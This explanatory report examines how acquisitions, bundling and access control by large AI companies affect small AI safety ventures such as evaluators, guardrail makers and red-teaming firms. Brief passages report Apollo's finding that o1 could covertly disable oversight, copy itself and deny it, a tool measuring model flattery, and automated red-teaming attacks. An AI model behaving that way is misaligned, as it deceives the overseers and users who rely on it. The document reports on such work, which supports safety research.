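# Large AI companies and the survival of small AI safety ventures

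## What do small AI safety ventures sell, and how could large companies crowd them out?

An AI safety venture is a small company or nonprofit that mainly tests, explains, guards or certifies AI systems, or offers a safer AI product. Its customers may be frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, or other businesses that use chatbots or automated agents. It usually depends on a much larger company. A testing firm needs a developer to give it access to an unreleased model. A firm that sells filtering software needs a place on the cloud platform where its buyers already run their AI, and a chat app for teenagers needs an app store to carry it.

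The larger companies can buy these ventures, give away a rival tool, or decline to deal with them. Whether they do so often enough to crowd the ventures out is partly a question for competition economists. It also directly affects safety, because a developer without outside examiners evaluates its own work. A counterargument is that governments could supervise a few big developers more easily than many developers, in which case losing some small firms might be tolerable.

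### The ventures

Evaluators run structured tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer does not want. According to its paper *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 on tasks with conflicting goals. It checked whether the model tried to switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data, and whether it denied doing so when asked afterwards. Apollo concluded that o1 was capable of basic scheming. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. It explained that demand for its tests was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It also raised money from investors and set up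 a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring coding agents.

Interpretability firms study a model's internal workings to explain or change its behaviour. Goodfire sells a platform on which its own researchers and customers inspect a model, adjust its behaviour and monitor it in use. Goodfire is small only in comparison with the large AI companies. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

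Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells both guardrails and red teaming. A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs in use and blocks whatever breaks a rule. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Link (2026) reports in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that more than 15,000 people compete in the company's public contest to break AI models. Their attempts have produced over a million recorded attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train both its guardrail and its automated attacker. A competitor could copy the software more easily than it could attract as many contestants.

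Certifiers and insurers sell AI companies a way to reassure their customers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). The voice-AI company ElevenLabs has since obtained a certificate under the AIUC-1 standard and insurance for its agents, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The governance adviser Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argued that an insurer who puts a price on jailbreaks and data leaks will discipline companies faster than any framework document. That is probably too hopeful for now. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* argues that insurers need a more developed assurance industry before they can play this part, and that insurance will mainly cover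 legal liability, which leaves out many of the risks AI poses.

Makers of safer consumer products sell directly to the public. One example is Confer, an AI assistant that encrypts conversations so that its operator cannot read them. Its creator, Moxie Marlinspike, also created the messaging app Signal. Consumers might want other kinds of safety besides privacy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists protection of children from image-based abuse and protection of vulnerable users from chatbots that reinforce harmful beliefs. It describes the science on image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and identifies the difficulties as common standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot remove. If this is right, a small firm with a good product in that field will find the research easier than getting the product onto people's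 phones.

The types overlap. Apollo now sells monitoring software as well as tests, and developers cite Gray Swan's attacks in their system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of a new model.

### Two markets

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, sorts the commercial opportunities into three layers: tools for developers of frontier models, for firms that build applications on those models, and for enterprises and governments that use the applications. Crowding out works much the same way in the last two layers, so they can be treated as one market and the first layer as another.

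Frontier developers buy in-depth testing, and there are very few of them. Apollo Research lists 16 published assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, some covering two models. Twelve concerned OpenAI's models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. The list doesn't record income, so it cannot show how much of Apollo's budget depends on any one developer, but it does show how few buyers there are. Because buyers are few and the work requires unusual trust, a supplier cannot replace a lost customer by advertising. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Gray Swan runs private contests for frontier developers, sometimes on models without guardrails, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

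OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists checking safety claims, protecting against blind spots, and increasing transparency as reasons for such scrutiny. These are good reasons for a developer to pay for it or permit it, but a developer acting on them alone can stop when the scrutiny becomes inconvenient.

The second market has thousands of potential buyers and many sellers. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists 457 vendors in 29 countries, 262 of them founded between 2023 and 2025. Of the 457, 298 sell tools for observing and governing AI agents, 233 sell guardrails and related controls, and 94 sell red teaming, with some vendors counted in more than one category. The count is generous. Prompt Security is itself a vendor, 143 of the entries are older security companies that have repositioned themselves,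 and much of what the vendors offer, such as browser controls and identity checks for software agents, is ordinary corporate security applied to AI.

Businesses seldom buy independent opinions of their AI systems. Partnership on AI found low demand for outside assurance among companies that deploy AI, which it attributed partly to unclear regulatory expectations and limited awareness. Monitoring after deployment is the least requested assurance service. Hundreds of vendors sell observation tools, but these tools don't provide an independent judgement. A bank will pay for software that stops its agent from leaking account details. It has much less reason to pay an outsider to conclude, perhaps in public, that the agent is unsafe, unless a regulator, an insurer or a large client insists. So a venture that depends on selling independent judgements to ordinary businesses may fail even without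 competition from a large company.

Some ventures sell to both frontier developers and other large companies, and use their work for the developers as a credential when selling to the others. Gray Swan has over 20 customers across the two groups. Link quoted a Gray Swan investor who presented the venture's place in developers' system cards as the reason other companies should trust it. If a developer ended such a relationship, the venture could therefore lose sales to other companies as well as the developer's contract.

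### The incumbents

An incumbent is an established company with market power over the models, cloud computing, devices, messaging or enterprise security that smaller firms need to reach customers. The main incumbents are similar in the United States and Europe, because American companies hold most of these positions in both.

| Type of incumbent | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
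| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | The American developers; Mistral AI | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The same three; smaller local providers such as OVHcloud | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent |
| Device and messaging platforms | Apple, Google, Meta | Apple, Google, Meta, Samsung | Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi |
| Security vendors | Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, CrowdStrike | The American vendors; Check Point of Israel | Qihoo 360, Qi An Xin |

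Security vendors already hold the contracts through which large businesses buy protection, and they have been acquiring other firms. Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco top Prompt Security's list of acquirers. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy two AI testing and monitoring firms. In China, the large technology companies and the specialists have at least taken part in the same discussions. Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did people from RealAI, a Chinese AI security company, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

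One company may be a venture's customer, supplier, investor and rival at once. Anthropic is a potential rival of Goodfire because it runs its own interpretability research, but it also invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the conflict-of-interest rules for this work.

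Gray Swan is just as closely tied to large companies. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind sponsor prizes in its contest, and it tests models for frontier developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Snowflake, a data-platform company, invested in Gray Swan through its venture arm and builds Gray Swan's guardrail into its own platform, so it is both a part-owner and a sales channel. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee has twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

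In other cases, the large company is a supplier. The security-testing firm SpecterOps (2026) joined OpenAI's partner network to offer customers testing with OpenAI's specialised cyber models, so OpenAI both supplies part of the service and helps the firm reach buyers. Personal investments are a weaker tie, because an individual shareholder with a small stake cannot cut off a venture's access to a model. An Anthropic co-founder invested in AIUC, and individuals at OpenAI and Anthropic backed the guardrail start-up White Circle, according to SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M* (2026).

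These ties give the larger company several ways to influence a venture, and a venture with one partner in four roles may hesitate to publish something that partner dislikes. But none of the ties proves harm. A developer's investment can also keep a venture alive and signal to other buyers that its technology works.

### Three routes to crowding out

The most visible way for a large company to crowd out a small venture is to buy it. Authorities review larger purchases under merger control law, which lets them block a deal or attach conditions. Some deals are structured to not look like acquisitions, such as acquihires, in which the buyer takes on a start-up's staff and often licenses its technology, with or without buying the company. A killer acquisition is the purchase of a young rival in order to stop its competing product. The term does not apply when the buyer folds the product into a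 larger one and keeps selling it.

Pricing crowds out specialists more slowly. An incumbent that earns its money from models or cloud services can include a guardrail at no extra charge. This is a form of bundling, which means selling or giving one product together with another so that buyers have less reason to buy it separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the built-in filter stops 90 of every 100 attacks and the specialist's stops 97. If each had its own price, a buyer would compare the extra protection with the difference in price. But a buyer who already has the built-in filter would pay the specialist's full price to stop only seven more attacks in every 100, so the specialist can lose the sale even with the better product. Bundling also saves many businesses money and gives a guardrail to businesses that would never have bought one.

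The last route is control of access or distribution. A developer decides which outsiders may test a model before release and what they may publish afterwards. A cloud marketplace, app store or messaging service decides which products reach its users and on what terms. Competition lawyers use the term "foreclosure" when a powerful firm uses such a position to deny rivals the customers or inputs they need to compete. Refusing access is not always foreclosure, since a developer may have sound security reasons for keeping outsiders away from an unreleased model.

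All three routes can do damage before any large company takes them. If investors expect an incumbent to copy or bundle whatever succeeds near its business, they may decline to fund start-ups there. Economists call such an area a kill zone. A list of closures and purchases will miss the ventures that were never founded as a result.

### What would count as crowding out

Start-ups often fail, and many successful ones choose to be acquired, so the number of ventures that disappeared is by itself weak evidence of crowding out. Showing that an incumbent crowded out a venture requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the incumbent had not bought the venture, denied it access or bundled a rival tool. The comparison must also specify whether the firm, its work or the independence of that work was lost, because each can survive or fail separately. Independence here means that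 the developer being evaluated does not own the evaluator, pay it, control its access or decide what it publishes.

Larkfield, an invented evaluator with 20 staff, tests 12 models a year for four developers and publishes a report on each. One of the developers buys it, keeps all the staff, and gives them more computing power and earlier access to its models. Two years later, Larkfield is no longer an independent firm, but its staff test 40 systems a year. All 40 belong to the owner, because the other three developers have stopped sending their unreleased models to a competitor's subsidiary. The staff now work for a company they used to judge from outside, and it controls their pay and what they publish. An outsider therefore has less reason than before to believe a favourable report from them, even if every test in it is better.

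A venture's work can continue after it closes if it released its tools for anyone to use. A venture can also prosper but change its work, as when a team that set out to study catastrophic risks finds that customers would rather pay for dashboards. When Apollo became a company, it tried to guard against that kind of change by reserving two board seats for directors who are independent of both the company and its funders and have a mandate to put the mission first. The second seat is to be added when the board grows to six.

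Whether Larkfield's sale counts as crowding out depends on facts the announcement would not include. If the firm had four months of cash left and no other bidder, the sale saved its work, and its independence was about to end anyway. If its order book was full, the sale removed a working outside examiner. If a security vendor had also made an offer, Larkfield would have stopped being a separate company either way, but under the vendor its staff might have kept judging all four developers without belonging to any of them. Bank balances and losing bids seldom become public, so for real ventures the best available substitute is usually what happened to similar firms that no incumbent bought or undercut.

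## How many safety ventures have been bought, and what happened to their tools?

Between August 2024 and November 2026, companies bought, agreed to buy or hired the staff of at least 18 ventures that test, monitor or guard AI systems. Security vendors made ten of these deals and frontier developers made three. The other five buyers were a device maker, a cloud provider, a consultancy and two software companies. Most of the products are still on sale, often under the buyer's name. Three products closed to outside customers, two of them after deals with frontier developers.

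### The deals

The table gives the date each deal was announced, and a price only if the buyer disclosed it or journalists reported it. Some entries are safety ventures only in a broad sense. Weights & Biases and Neptune mainly helped researchers track training runs, and Faculty is a consultancy that does much else besides testing AI models. They are included because developers or governments used their tools or staff to check models.

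| Announced | Venture | Buyer | Price, where known | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence (US) | Cisco | – | Cisco built it into its AI Defense product |
| Early 2025, public later | WhyLabs (US) | Apple | – | Service closed; code free for anyone to use |
| March 2025 | Weights & Biases (US) | CoreWeave | About $1.7 billion (reported) | Still on sale |
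| April 2025 | Protect AI (US) | Palo Alto Networks | Over $500 million (reported) | Now part of the buyer's Prisma AIRS product |
| June 2025 | Invariant Labs (Switzerland) | Snyk | – | Snyk continues its open-source scanner |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security (Israel) | SentinelOne | About $250 million (reported) | Still on sale |
| August 2025 | Humanloop, staff only (UK) | Anthropic | – | Service closed in September 2025 |
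| September 2025 | CalypsoAI (Ireland) | F5 | $180 million | F5 sells it as a guardrail and a red-teaming tool |
| September 2025 | Lakera (Switzerland) | Check Point | About $300 million (reported) | Still on sale |
| November 2025 | SPLX (Croatia and US) | Zscaler | – | Still on sale |
| December 2025 | Neptune (Poland) | OpenAI | Under $400 million in shares (reported) | Service closed in March 2026 |
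| January 2026 | Faculty (UK) | Accenture | Over $1 billion (reported) | Joins Accenture's consulting business |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo (US) | OpenAI | – | Open-source tool continues; OpenAI is adding it to its agent platform |
| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI (US) | Anaconda | – | Still on sale |
| August 2026 | Virtue AI (US) | Fortinet | – | Fortinet is adding it to its AI security range |
| September 2026 | Haize Labs (US) | Beacon | – | Staff become Beacon's research group |
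| November 2026 | Fiddler (US) | CrowdStrike | – | Deal agreed |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode (US) | CrowdStrike | – | Deal agreed; still on sale |

Cisco and F5 count as security vendors, although both also sell networking equipment. If they were moved to the "other" group, security vendors would still have eight deals, far more than the frontier developers.

Security vendors have a reason to buy AI safety ventures, because the large businesses they supply now want protection for their AI systems. Fortinet bought Virtue AI for its automated testing and its protection of AI systems in use, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). Anaconda, which supplies companies with software for programming in Python, had a similar motive. It bought Enkrypt AI for security and compliance features to add to its development platform, according to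 SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

Some people in the industry expect more acquisitions. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), the analyst Jonathan Care expects some categories of AI security product to last and others to become features of larger products. Resellers are trying to make the same distinction before they commit to a supplier. Justin Tibbs of the reseller Presidio says in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) that telling useful young companies from those with a narrow feature was a growing priority. If Care is right, many guardrail start-ups would become part of larger products even if no incumbent behaved badly.

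Purchases are also routine in cybersecurity as a whole. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists 39 deals announced in September 2026, and Kovacs's next monthly roundup lists 37 for October. The 18 deals in the table average fewer than one a month. A security start-up that filtered email instead of AI prompts would also have had a good chance of being bought by a bigger vendor.

A venture bought by a security vendor usually stays independent of the developers whose models it tests. For example, a bank that uses Lakera's guardrail on a chatbot built with Claude now buys the guardrail from Check Point, which has no frontier model to promote. But the bank loses a separate supplier and may find it harder to buy the guardrail without Check Point's other products.

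Faculty's new owner, Accenture, has closer ties to a developer. It is one of four consulting firms that OpenAI enlisted in 2026 to bring its agent platform to large businesses, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. A consultancy that earns fees from installing a developer's agents has some reason to avoid finding fault with them.

The share of the field that has been sold depends heavily on how one defines the field. Prompt Security's map of AI security lists 457 vendors, and 18 deals would be about 4 percent of them. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* covers a much narrower group of six commercial red-teaming platforms. Three of the six found buyers within a year. Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025, Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI the following August, and CrowdStrike signed an agreement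 to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026. Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan remain independent. The sample is small, but it suggests that red-teaming specialists are much more likely to sell than the average vendor on Prompt Security's list.

Seven of the 18 ventures had European roots, and American companies bought five of them. Check Point, an Israeli company, bought Lakera. Accenture, which is legally based in Dublin but does about half its business in the Americas, bought Faculty. European buyers who want a guardrail or a testing service from a locally owned company therefore have fewer choices than in 2024. The table contains no Chinese ventures, which work under different rules and for different customers.

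The three companies in the table that frontier developers bought all sold tools for building or testing AI systems, and Promptfoo had the most users of the three. No frontier developer in the table bought a firm whose main business was examining that developer's unreleased models. Apollo Research and its peers have not yet been bought in this way, as the invented evaluator Larkfield was.

### Promptfoo

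Promptfoo began as a side project of Ian Webster, who led the team that built language-model products at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. He found that ordinary security scanners could not detect chatbot failures, such as promising a customer something the chatbot had no authority to offer. He wrote a testing tool on nights and weekends, released the code, and founded a company around it with Michael D'Angelo in 2024.

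Promptfoo automates red teaming. A user describes what an AI application is for, and the tool generates attacks suited to that purpose. It sends them through the application's chat window or programming interface, records which ones succeed, and uses the results to produce harder ones. With a travel-booking chatbot, for example, it might pose as a customer and try to extract somebody else's itinerary. The attacks cover more than 50 types of weakness, according to Cankurt's *Promptfoo*. Users can also put the same questions to models from several developers and compare the answers.

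Promptfoo had 23 staff when it was sold. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo report that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that 130,000 used it each month, and that its users included teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The Next Web gives much lower figures of 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies. The two accounts are compatible because the lower figures date from July 2025 and the corporate one covers only companies running the enterprise version.

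Investors had put about $23.4 million into Promptfoo, including $18.4 million in July 2025. That round valued the company at $86 million, according to the PitchBook data in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* also cites PitchBook but gives a valuation of $119 million. OpenAI did not disclose the sale price.

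On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI agents. Frontier would include automated red teaming as standard, along with records that businesses could show their auditors. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo also promised to keep supporting existing customers and a wide range of other companies' models. By April the Promptfoo project page described the tool as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code.

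Promptfoo probably didn't sell because it was short of money, and without the deal it would very likely still be a separate company today. If each of its 23 employees cost $400,000 a year, a generous guess, the payroll would be $9.2 million. The July 2025 funding round alone would have covered that for two years, leaving aside computing costs and any income from customers. OpenAI announced the deal only eight months after that round. The founders said they sold because joining OpenAI was the fastest way to get their work into the models and the infrastructure beneath them.

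Development of the tool has continued. ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded release 0.121.13 on 28 May 2026. Agent Security Index dates release 0.125.1 to 25 October and records code changes on 9 November. The project's stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, rose from about 22,000 in early June to about 27,000 five months later. The number of contributors rose from 248 at the time of the deal, by The Next Web's count, to 394 in Cankurt's November review. The two sources may have counted differently, but there is no sign that outside programmers have left.

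Support for rival models has continued too. Cankurt's list of recent changes includes support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was added three releases before support for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A later release updated the connection to Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. This is better evidence than the pledge, because OpenAI could have let support for Claude fall behind without announcing anything.

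Promptfoo could still be biased in a less obvious way. A company choosing between GPT and Claude for its customer-service agent can run identical tests on both with Promptfoo, but OpenAI now employs the people who decide which attacks the tool includes by default. If their selection happened to favor OpenAI's models, that would be much harder to spot than a missing model. Outsiders can read the open-source code and object, but they can't do the same with whatever OpenAI builds inside Frontier.

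Cankurt calls the future of the open-source project unclear. That seems too gloomy given the record so far, but it is fair about the promises, since neither OpenAI nor the founders said how long the support would last or how many people would work on it. If OpenAI stopped, the licence would let anyone copy the existing code and carry on. But a copy would need its own programmers to keep up with new attacks, and it would lack the commercial version, which large companies depend on for features such as shared reports. Agent Security Index notes that the free edition is limited to 10,000 test attacks a month.

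### Tools that closed

Customers of Humanloop had no such protection. Humanloop, a London start-up, ran an online service where companies wrote and tested instructions for language models, then monitored how well the models followed them. In July 2025 it told customers that the service would close. In August Anthropic hired its three founders and most of its staff in an acquihire, but said it had taken none of Humanloop's assets or intellectual property. The service ended on 8 September, which gave customers about two months to move their tests elsewhere.

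Neptune's software let researchers follow thousands of measurements while a model trained, so they could catch a run going wrong before it wasted weeks of computing. OpenAI was already a customer when it announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company. Neptune closed its service to all other customers the following March.

Neither deal looks much like a killer acquisition. Anthropic offered some prompt-testing features to developers who used its models, so it competed slightly with Humanloop, but Humanloop competed far more directly with other start-ups that sold the same kind of service. OpenAI offered no training tracker that competed with Neptune's. Both buyers seem mainly to have wanted skilled people, and OpenAI also seems to have wanted Neptune's tool, which it already relied on.

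The Neptune deal comes closer to foreclosure, because a developer bought a supplier of research tools that its competitors can no longer use. The harm was probably modest, since those competitors could switch to Weights & Biases or build a tracker themselves.

How each product reached its users made a large difference. Promptfoo runs on the customer's own computer under a licence that OpenAI cannot withdraw from existing copies. Humanloop and Neptune ran as online services, which customers lose when the owner turns off the servers. An open licence, or a contractual right to the code if the service ends, therefore protects a business against a future acquisition better than a founder's promise to stay independent.

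Haize Labs changed its work without being bought by a large AI company. Leonard Tang co-founded it in 2024. It did red teaming for frontier developers, sold a monitoring platform to large enterprises and helped small businesses for free. In September 2026 it sold itself to Beacon, a Toronto holding company that owns 45 software firms serving customers such as campgrounds and builders. According to *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026), the staff became Beacon's applied research group, and Tang now leads work on the AI system that Beacon installs across its companies.

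Beacon does not compete with OpenAI or the security vendors, and it does not control access to frontier models. Even so, the Haize Labs team, which used to look for faults in those models, now has a different main task. Tang presented the move as a choice, saying that "the Fortune 500 will have no shortage of AI" and that smaller businesses were the harder problem. Beacon did not disclose the terms, so it is impossible to tell whether Haize Labs had better offers, or whether free tools from larger companies had made its old business less attractive. The sale shows that frontier developers can lose an outside tester even if they neither buy it nor shut it out.

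### Goodfire and other ventures that stayed independent

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff were then trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and Goodfire's tools might have helped them.

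The talks were about either buying Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. The talks ended without a sale, reportedly in part because Goodfire's executives saw more upside in staying independent.

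Goodfire had the money to refuse. Its $150 million round in February had valued it at $1.25 billion, about a quarter of the price OpenAI considered a few months later. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Anthropic had invested in the earlier $50 million round. In a statement Goodfire published at the time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Goodfire's line of research one of the best bets for making models understandable.

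Goodfire also has customers that do not build frontier models. It works with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. It also examined a model from Prima Mente, a health start-up, that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA, and found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments. SiliconANGLE noted that the scientific literature had not previously covered the diagnostic value of fragment length. A company with customers like these can survive losing a frontier developer's business, whereas an evaluator that works almost entirely for two or three developers would find it harder to turn one down.

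Goodfire's case counts against a simple version of the kill-zone argument. Investors put $150 million into the interpretability start-up even though Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all had their own interpretability teams. Interest from an incumbent then raised the price somebody was willing to consider. But Goodfire is unusual. Its February round alone was more than six times what Promptfoo raised in total as an independent company, and very few safety ventures employ researchers whom a developer's chief executive seeks out by name.

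Because the purchase failed, Goodfire could become one of the outside assessors that OpenAI brought in during November 2026, rather than a department examining its own employer. The talks may still matter, because a start-up that has discussed a multibillion-dollar sale with a developer has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it, at least while a second offer is possible.

In October 2026, OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. Trail of Bits is a New York security firm with more than 100 staff that finds and repairs flaws in open-source software. It is more an ordinary security company than an AI safety venture, but its automated bug-finding system, which uses AI, won $3 million for second place in a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

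Engineers at Trail of Bits already use OpenAI's security models to look for flaws in open-source projects, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *OpenAI拟收购Trail of Bits，加码网络安全业务*. The firm's founders thought the same flaws kept returning because security companies kept too much knowledge to themselves. They decided to solve each problem once and release the resulting tool, and the firm now maintains over 100 open-source projects. If OpenAI bought the firm, users of those projects would face the same uncertainty as Promptfoo's users, but across far more software.

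Smaller ventures are also still raising money, including Apollo Research, AIUC ($15 million) and White Circle ($11 million). These sums are tiny by the standards of the largest AI companies, but they would pay for a team the size of Promptfoo's for a year or more. Alspach's list of ten AI security start-ups for the first half of 2026 included some that had raised significant new rounds, which he linked to surging demand for products that secure AI agents.

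Funding announcements are a weak test of whether investors avoid areas near incumbents, because companies don't announce failed rounds. Investment may also have moved towards products that a security vendor would want to buy. A guardrail fits easily into such a vendor's product range, but an evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings about frontier models has fewer likely buyers. Investors hoping to profit from a sale would have to consider that.

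### What the count leaves out

No authority keeps a register of AI safety ventures, so there is no complete list to check for those that have disappeared. The public record can also be misleading. WhyLabs, a Seattle company that monitored AI models for errors and attacks, appeared to have failed in early 2025, when it told customers that it was discontinuing operations and released its platform's code. A European Commission list of acquisitions later showed that Apple had bought it. The Commission publishes these lists because European law requires the largest digital platforms to report their purchases. OpenAI and Anthropic were not subject to that requirement when they made the deals in the table, and many small purchases are also below the size at which companies must notify merger authorities.

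The table misses some deals. Prompt Security's map lists Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as the most frequent acquirers, but each appears in the table only once. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks confirmed another AI security purchase in September 2026. Adding such deals would widen the security vendors' lead. Coker's next monthly roundup reports that Anthropic bought a cybersecurity start-up in October, and a broader definition of a safety venture might add that deal to the frontier developers' total.

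Small closures are harder to find than small purchases. A buyer has reason to issue a press release, while a nonprofit with four staff may fail to renew its grant and stop updating its website. Lists of current tools also omit products that disappeared before the lists were made. The three companies in the table that closed were all well known enough for someone to write about them.

The reasons for a sale are seldom public either. Investors had put about $23 million into Prompt Security before SentinelOne bought it for a reported $250 million, which looks like a success for all its shareholders. But 11 of the 18 deals in the table have no known price, and each of those could have been either a good return or a rescue from bankruptcy.

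## Can an independent safety tool compete with free or bundled ones?

An independent tool can survive next to a free one if buyers will pay enough for its advantages to cover its costs. The large AI and cloud companies have made this harder by offering filters and testing software free or at very low prices. This threatens sellers of basic filters most. Evaluators who sell their own judgement face much less risk, and at least one has saved work by adopting a free tool.

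### Why large companies give safety tools away

Two products are complements if a lower price for one leads people to buy more of the other. Safety tools are complements to models and cloud computing, because a bank that can filter its chatbot's answers is more willing to launch the chatbot and pay for the model behind it. As an invented example, suppose a filter costs a cloud company $300 a month to run for each customer, and each customer brings in $3,000 a month in profit from renting models. Giving the filter to ten customers costs $3,000 a month, so the company gains if more than one of them would not have rented a model without it. A start-up that sells only the filter has no model sales to cover the cost of giving it away.

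Some free tools lead directly to model sales. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often and how severely a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as flattering a deluded user. In each test, an auditor model plays the user, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10. The sample test in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* uses Claude models as auditor and judge and an OpenAI model as the target, so a user who copied it would pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's evaluation service also generates model sales. According to Finout's *Understanding AWS Bedrock*, customers pay only for the model use when a model does the judging, while each task for a human judge costs $0.21.

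Meta was fairly open about this motive. *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025), which introduced the filter Llama Guard 4, said Meta hoped its releases would make it easier for developers to build with its Llama models.

The complement argument doesn't fully explain why these tools are free. Developers built several of them for their own use, and publishing them costs little extra. Anthropic has used Petri, a broader testing tool related to Bloom, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free red-teaming toolkit, connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Supporting other companies' models does little to promote Microsoft's own, though it may help sell the cloud service on which customers run them.

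Governments also compete with vendors. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, has offered its evaluation toolkit Inspect for free since May 2024. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to the toolkit. Apollo Research dropped its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, built its testing platform on it. The September 2026 release, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, gives users over 200 ready-made evaluations. Although the institute has no models to sell, a start-up selling evaluation software to Apollo or METR would have to compete with its free toolkit.

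### What the tools cost

In December 2024 Amazon made the sharpest price cut, on two filters in Bedrock Guardrails, the safety service on its cloud platform for AI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) reports a cut of 80 percent for content filters, which catch material such as hate speech, and 85 percent for filters that block topics chosen by the customer. Both now cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, so the old prices must have been $0.75 and $1.00. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still listed $0.15 for content filters in May 2026.

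European customers may pay more. *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, on AWS's separate European site, lists both filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units for the older "classic" tier. The newer Standard tier handles misspellings better and supports up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

Microsoft's filter has become cheaper too. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) gave a launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 text records, and Turbo360's guide to Azure costs now lists $0.38. Microsoft also offers a free version limited to 5,000 text records a month. Google's service is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and then costs $0.10 per million, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters long in English.

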